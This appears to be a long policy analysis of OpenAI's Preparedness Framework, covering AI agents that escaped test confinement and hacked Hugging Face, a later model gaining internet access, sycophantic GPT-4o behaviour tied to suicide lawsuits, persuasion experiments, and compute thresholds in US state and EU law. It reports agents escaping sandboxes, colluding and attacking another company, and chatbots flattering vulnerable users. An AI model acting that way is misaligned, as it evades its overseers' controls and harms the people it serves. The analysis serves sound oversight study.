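OpenAI also said that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was rewriting the document and adds, in Axios's words rather than OpenAI's, that most of it dates back to 2023. That slightly understates how much the text had changed, since in April 2025 OpenAI changed the thresholds, dropped persuasion and divided up model autonomy. The date is more accurate for the structure, which still consisted of separate risk areas with graded levels and made release the main checkpoint. On 28 May 2026, two days after an agent first gained unintended internet access, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework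 "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The rewrite was late by OpenAI's own schedule. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still using the 2025 version when it designated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, there were also reports by then that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which the company disputes.

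The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration flaw. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. The company stopped the work at once, although its staff had let the test go on after seeing a similar warning in June.

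In November OpenAI described a system in which release is no longer the main safety checkpoint. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape confinement. It no longer relies on sandboxes alone, and also monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

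OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside groups, whose first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of groups but pointed out that they would not have the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by the beginning of December. Around that time, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI should surpass human abilities, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). OpenAI had changed its practices within weeks of the break-in, but the framework, which outsiders could hold it to, had apparently not changed in more than four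 months.

### Imagination, follow-through or negligence

The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the research model was unmonitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. Outsiders had made a related mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are often critical of AI companies, argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology and address its specific risks one at a time. They now admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread deployment. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had no product to protect, so their admission suggests that commercial pressure was not the only reason people overlooked these risks.

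But failure of imagination is only part of the explanation. Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual self-proliferation. OpenAI itself had warned about sandboxes 15 months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. People may have failed to imagine the form the danger took, with agents on separate tasks working together and attacking another company over a test result.

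Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thinks OpenAI failed to follow its own policy. He told Nolan that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use the defence it had given for GPT-5.3-Codex. He is right about the model, but the clearest evidence of its autonomy was the hack, which had not happened when OpenAI set up the test. The signals from May and June are a stronger basis for the charge, because by then OpenAI's staff had seen agents doing what the 2025 text warned about.

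Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed ordinary negligence. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident, but don't expect today's methods to be enough for more capable agents. Negligence explains Anthropic's misconfigured tests particularly well. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly mundane. The September escape offers some support for both views, because it came after two months of security work but also involved a configuration flaw.

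For OpenAI, the failure to act on a known warning explains the most. The focus on release helps explain why tests had weaker protection than products, so the case for anchoring is reasonable there, though incomplete. By late May, OpenAI had evidence, and it already had monitors it could have extended to the tests. It said it had put them elsewhere because it considered training and internal use riskier, but this reason became much weaker once agents had started getting out. Anchoring explains less about the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The staff on call had traced the alert to the message board, but they seem to have lacked a clear rule about when to stop a test and who could do it. OpenAI began writing such rules after the break-in.

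## Persuasion and users' mental health

In the April 2025 revision that divided up model autonomy, OpenAI also dropped persuasion, which it had tracked since December 2023. Ten days later it finished rolling out a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it, and that summer a family sued over their son's suicide. Keeping the 2023 category probably would not have caught these harms, because it was about elections, scams and the control of states.

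### Four levels of persuasion

OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasion it could supply at almost no cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of work, such as a personal conversation with each voter or a polished podcast, so a model that supplied it very cheaply could matter even if its messages were no better than a person's.

| Level in 2023 | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI expected |
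|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical stranger | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, scams and phishing |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

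At the higher levels, OpenAI had in mind someone who uses the model to move other people towards a goal. In its example of a model rated High, it wanted to stop foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reports that Altman had recently predicted AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence.

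A lonely person might talk to a chatbot every night for months and get worse because it keeps agreeing with their darkest thoughts. Nobody is trying to persuade this person of anything, and the chatbot only strengthens a belief they already held, so comparing its writing with a newspaper column doesn't measure the danger. The Critical level comes closest to covering this harm, since suicide is against a person's natural interest, but a model reaches Critical only if it can convince almost anyone. If a chatbot harmed one user in 100,000 this way, it would harm 8,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week by October 2025. It would still be far below Critical, and OpenAI could have rated it Medium and released it.

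One of OpenAI's sample tests from 2023 involved long-term conversations with a digital "friend", which was a model for some participants and a real person for others. The outcome to measure was the participants' belief about a political issue, but testers could have used the same design to measure loneliness or dependence.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) reported results from persuasion tests. The model's articles and text conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put GPT-4o just inside the Medium risk category. OpenAI rated its voice Low risk. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted political preferences 65 per cent as much as conversations with a person.

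In a separate section of the same report, on societal impacts, OpenAI described testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model and used phrases such as "This is our last day together." It warned that people might become emotionally dependent on the model and said it would study this further. OpenAI knew about the problem, then, eight months before it dropped persuasion. But it did not rate emotional reliance as it did persuasion, for which a high rating could stop a release.

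### The five criteria

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Slow psychological harm to many users meets some of these criteria more easily than others.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm. For slow psychological harm, the path is easy to describe. A developer trains a model partly on users' approval, the model learns to agree with them, and some vulnerable users act on beliefs that a friend would have questioned.

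A risk is measurable if tests can closely track the potential for harm. Testers can write messages from an imaginary user in crisis and grade the replies. Measuring months of reliance is harder because it requires a long study of real people, and the developer may replace the model before the study ends. This risk therefore only partly meets the criterion.

Severity depends on whether deaths are counted per conversation or across all users. A conversation with one user might contribute to one death, but the total across hundreds of millions of users could reach thousands. OpenAI does not say whether separate deaths over several years can add up to a single severe harm.

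A risk is net new if nobody could have used the tools of 2021 to produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost or with the same actor. Suicide and delusion long predate chatbots, but in 2021 no company could offer hundreds of millions of people a fluent private conversation about their troubles at any hour. Slow harm to users' mental health therefore arguably meets the test, although OpenAI's wording refers to a "threat actor" and this harm doesn't need one.

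Finally, people must feel the harm as soon as it happens, or it must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A death cannot be remedied for the person who dies, but slow harm does not meet this requirement, because thousands of deaths accumulate gradually and the company can prevent many of them by changing the model.

The severity and speed criteria conflict for this kind of harm. Such harm becomes severe only when many cases add up over time, but harm that accumulates this slowly is not instantaneous and leaves time for a remedy. A framework for sudden catastrophes can reasonably exclude it, as long as someone else monitors the total and has the power to act on it.

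### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without going through them one by one. It also thought many of these risks needed society-wide solutions, and it supported technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Most of this again concerned politics, but OpenAI added that it was still studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

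*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the next day. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children" or people who know little about AI. The harm she described fits the later lawsuits better than anything in OpenAI's four levels. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon, so terms of service were a reasonable way to handle it.

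Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. The only technical ground he could find for excluding it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought this reasoning was wrong about persuasion, because a very persuasive AI could convince people not to undo its effects. This is a good argument about a model near the Critical level. It applies less directly to a model that merely agrees with people, though a weaker version still holds because someone who depends on a chatbot may defend it and be slow to report a problem.

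### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic than the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

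OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. In a first post, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

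The update had passed OpenAI's review. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

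OpenAI would probably have released this update even if it had kept persuasion as a Tracked Category. Its persuasion tests measured political opinions, and a model rated Medium could still be released. The more important omission dates from before the revision, when OpenAI built its release tests mainly around users who want to do harm. The first catastrophe frameworks may have encouraged this focus, but they cannot fully explain it, because online companies were fighting abusive users long before these frameworks existed.

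### Lawsuits, estimates and new safeguards

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025, and his parents, Matt and Maria, sued OpenAI later that year. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company argued Adam's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Several more families filed wrongful death suits that November.

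Later plaintiffs describe a gradual process. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT for almost three years for homework and hobbies. In January he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that over three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. They say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents the family, announced two other suits at the same time. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in those suits allege months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to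 develop psychosis.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. The eight suits are therefore closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent ones. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hook users with humanlike speech and sycophantic answers (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026).

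These are all allegations, and Oregon's case has barely begun. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone, but not whether that person would still have died without it. Lawyers also choose the worst cases, so lawsuits are weak evidence of how common the harm is.

OpenAI's estimates are more useful for judging scale. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. These figures do not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice. But if a small fraction of them got worse because of the model's answers, the total could reach the thousands specified in OpenAI's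 definition of severe harm.

OpenAI changed its safeguards after withdrawing the update. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October, 14 months after describing testers bonding with GPT-4o, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

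The safeguards still had gaps a year later. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers and rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Oregon cites the results in its complaint. On more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other source of help 25 per cent of the time. Testers can run such a check in days, so the difficulty of measuring months of reliance does not explain why these failures remained.

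### The persuasion experiments of 2026

Evidence on the original category, ordinary persuasion, also became much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI model.

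| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Only limiting the AI to human writing speed and length closed the gap, and it then matched the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without this limit, compared with 12 with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this volume of information explains much of its advantage. Inaccurate claims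 were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effects on political opinions also faded. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

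These models clearly exceed OpenAI's 2023 Medium level, which was the persuasiveness of a typical person. Whether they reach High is harder to judge, and assessors could disagree, because OpenAI never explained how to test for a "country-wide change agent". An AI that beats champion debaters and can talk to millions of people at once could reasonably qualify. But the participants were paid to have these conversations, and a campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of attention from ordinary voters. Since OpenAI dropped the category, it no longer has to decide whether a model reaches High, so the removal may matter more for elections than for the users in the lawsuits.

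The experiments are only indirect evidence about mental health, since they did not specifically recruit lonely or ill people and the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI. A small effect remains several months after a single conversation, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day does not go months between conversations.

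### Who was responsible for the risk

OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election would not qualify unless it led to one of these. OpenAI could have chosen a broader definition, as Shevlane and colleagues did in 2023 when they included large-scale political disruption in their definition of extreme harm. European officials also chose differently, though with some hesitation. In April 2025, according to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. OpenAI signed the final code, published that July, which requires signatories developing the most advanced models to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

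The code shows that keeping such a category was workable. It also covers influence over many exchanges, which OpenAI's article tests did not. But it defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A lonely teenager whose chatbot agrees with him too readily does not fit this definition well. European officials kept propagandists in their threat model, but they made no more provision than OpenAI for harm without an attacker.

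A catastrophe framework does not have to cover every harm, and people at OpenAI were working on parts of this one. Safety testers checked answers about suicide, researchers studied emotional reliance, and experienced staff tried out each model's personality. But until May 2025, none of this work gave anyone a clear duty to stop a release because a model was bad for users who liked it. OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the risks it tracked. It also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

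The removal of persuasion is a poor example of anchoring, because OpenAI abandoned part of its original list and gave reasons. Its neglect of users' mental health is a better example. OpenAI had warned about overreliance in 2023 and emotional reliance in 2024, and it could have tested for sycophancy earlier, since it began doing so within weeks of withdrawing the update. It gave good reasons for leaving these harms out of the catastrophe framework, but none for leaving them out of its release tests. Commercial pressure is a strong rival explanation, because people enjoy using a model that flatters them. The focus on malicious users helps explain why no test existed, but commercial pressure better explains why OpenAI overrode the testers who had doubts. When the company advertised for a new Head of Preparedness in December 2025, Altman cited models' effects on mental health, for which the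 framework still had no threshold.

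## Early definitions of danger written into law

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its framework by publishing a new version. Changing a statutory definition requires another law, so an early description of danger may last longer in a statute than in a company's policy. The US government's 2023 definition, however, lasted less than 15 months because one president issued it by executive order and the next revoked it.

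### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, seven weeks before OpenAI published its first framework. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

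- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The first example on the list involves a novice, but the other two don't require one, and the words "such as" allowed for other examples. The cyber example was also broader than the High level OpenAI published that December, because it didn't require hardened targets.

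The definition included models that someone could easily modify to gain these abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can remove a model's refusals.

Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to make developers report on planned and continuing training, the security of their models' weights and the results of red teaming. Until officials wrote testing guidance, those results had to cover a model's ability to help non-state actors with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, and replicate itself. Much of this fits an agent better than a chatbot, and developers had to start reporting before they released a model.

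The reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are specialised tools, closer to the drug-discovery software of 2022 than to a chatbot. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report those clusters. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

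All of Biden's figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary was then to update regularly.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's reporting requirement and the Secretary's duty to keep the thresholds current. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that shifts the main concern to cybersecurity and relies on voluntary measures instead of mandatory reports. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

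### One definition in three states

The 10^26 threshold remained in state law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report shaped a narrower bill, SB 53. He signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces this history. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

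*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

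New York's legislature had passed its own version, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to a *Guide to the RAISE Act*. It covered only models that had cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definition is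 "virtually identical" to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three state definitions refers to novices. They specify the quality of the help a model gives, whereas Biden's definition specified who receives it. A model that gives expert-level assistance to a trained virologist can therefore meet the state definition, which makes it broader on this point than OpenAI's 2025 High threshold. State legislators also added autonomous crime, which was not among Biden's examples. These changes do little to support the idea that lawmakers stayed anchored to a novice using a chatbot.

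The states exclude information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a remnant of the early comparisons with search engines. The exception keeps older chatbots out of the baseline, much as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 does. But a developer could argue that a plan assembled from many scattered papers is "substantially similar" to those papers.

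The states' definitions mostly dropped human-led cyberattacks. If professional hackers direct a model throughout an attack, the attack doesn't meet the condition about human oversight, however much damage it does. Biden's definition had no such condition. The states also left out persuasion, and by requiring a single incident, they excluded harm that accumulates across many users, such as the psychological harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

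California's SB 53 did cover harm before a model's release. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of models getting around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Because nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, it would be reportable only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and had done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

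### The European Union's broader test

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers significant effects on the European market from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has no casualty or damage figure. An explanatory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 110*, mentions specific dangers, including lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, self-replication, the use of tools, and harmful bias. The wording on CBRN weapons resembles Biden's, though European lawmakers, like the American states, did not specify non-experts.

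Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this level. Its criteria, which DATUREX reproduces from the Official Journal, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, its number of users and whether it handles biological sequences.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
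|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | Non-experts with CBRN weapons; cyberattackers; the model itself | Anyone who gets expert-level help with CBRN weapons; the model itself | No actor specified; the recital covers deliberate misuse and loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Serious risk, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Significant effect on the EU market, with no figure |
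| Training computation | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations |
| Who can change the threshold | The Secretary of Commerce, until revocation | The state legislature | The Commission |

Neither the states nor the EU kept the lower threshold for biological models. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the 10^23 figure in its guidelines instead helps determine whether a model that generates language or images is general-purpose. The American state laws would probably not cover a model trained only on DNA, even if it used more than 10^26 operations, because they require a frontier model to be designed for general use.

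### A model below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations. This is below the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws, so they don't cover the model. The developer then gives it 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, and it becomes good at long cyberattacks. The laws count later training by the developer, but this raises the total by only 19 per cent, to 9.5 × 10^25, so they still don't cover the model despite its new ability.

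Computation during use can add more ability, though it does not count as training. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack in one attempt out of five. If attempts are independent, someone who runs 16 of them has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^16) of succeeding at least once.

Counting the computation used to run the model would barely change the total. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Sixteen attempts of a million tokens each would raise the chance of success from 20 to 97 per cent, but would take only 3.2 × 10^18 operations, one 25-millionth of the original training. A regulator who wants to cover this model has to lower the threshold or look at what the model can do.

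The law may also leave no one responsible for a model that two companies trained. Suppose the developer publishes the original model's weights and another company adds 3 × 10^25 operations of training, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On a plain reading the model has no frontier developer, though a court might attribute the original training to the second company.

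European rules handle these cases better. The original model is at eight times the European threshold, so its developer is already covered. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company here used 37.5 per cent, so it would qualify, but it would not if it had used 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent. If a company can't estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10^25, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Even a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, could come under the rules if the Commission designated it because of its abilities.

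### Who can correct the definitions

Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It could, for example, propose a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cover the model above and less capable ones of the same size. The legislature would still have to enact any change. The yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so no official has to consider whether it should include human-led cyberattacks or persuasion.

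Starting in 2028, New York's regulator can use its annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the law. It can also add reporting requirements by regulation, and might use this power to ask covered companies how much their models improve with extra computation during use. But the statute sets the threshold, so the regulator probably couldn't extend the law to smaller models. Illinois also requires an annual report with recommended updates, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before enactment, requires the first report by January 2029.

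The European Commission has the strongest power. It must amend the computation threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It can do this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under authority from the Act. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the text was still 10^25.

### Fixed numbers and their price

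A computation threshold is more practical than a test of ability in one respect: a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. If a law covered only models with dangerous abilities, someone, usually the developer, would have to test a model to learn whether it needed testing. A Commission spokesperson made a similar case for the 10^23 criterion, saying companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether their models are covered (The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*). California tells its officials to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. This preference makes sense for a law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it also favours keeping computation as the test.

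Fixed definitions also protect rules from being weakened, because a company can't rewrite a statute the way OpenAI rewrote its framework. Biden's order was the easiest of these texts to update, since one official could change the numbers, but also the easiest to abolish.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it operates there. This uniformity saves companies work but makes it harder for any state to go first with a better definition. New York had its own casualty figure and gave it up, which is path dependence of the kind Arthur described.

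The 10^26 threshold is the best candidate for anchoring in these laws. It began as a placeholder, and the states use the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", which suggests they took the number from Biden's order. But California's legislators said they set it high to cover the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and require another law. Their reason for a high threshold is defensible, but it doesn't explain why they chose 10^26 in particular.

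European lawmakers have shown that a statute can change fairly quickly when a harm becomes obvious. Less than two years after the AI Act came into force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. Its recitals cite the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption. Even then, the change needed approval from the Parliament and the member states' governments. A compute threshold can fail without visible victims, because officials may never hear about a dangerous model that the law does not cover. California could reduce this problem by keeping 10^26 as the automatic test and letting an official designate smaller models with dangerous abilities, as the Commission can. Most developers would still know in advance whether the law covered them.

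## Teams, funding and copied frameworks

OpenAI can change its framework without a legislature's permission, but by the time it wants to, it may employ people whose jobs are based on the old categories. An early threat model could sustain itself this way. A company that lists biological weapons as a risk hires biologists, the biologists build tests, and the results give the company reasons to keep biological weapons on the list. In December 2023 OpenAI said that one advantage of separate categories was that it could use "domain-specific talent" to build tests for each one. Testers could also tune a model to one field to find the worst it could do there, and a danger in one field would not force OpenAI to restrict everything else.

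The loop is closer to path dependence than to anchoring, because it doesn't require anyone to misjudge the evidence. Whether it operates depends on who the companies hired, and there is little public information about that.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests new models for dangerous abilities. In a CV for a House hearing, Graham (2025) says he became its head in November 2022. Anthropic's six-month biology project ended in July 2023, so its findings cannot explain why the company created the post, but they do help explain why it then sought more staff. Anthropic reported that it finished the project with more experiments it wanted to run than when it started, and it advertised for staff in the same announcement. It asked for technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly, but not for biologists.

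A later recruitment post followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more closely. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company wanted engineers to build tests for the policy and scientists who specialised in autonomy, biosecurity or cyber. This is direct evidence that the policy's categories shape hiring, although biology was only one of the three.

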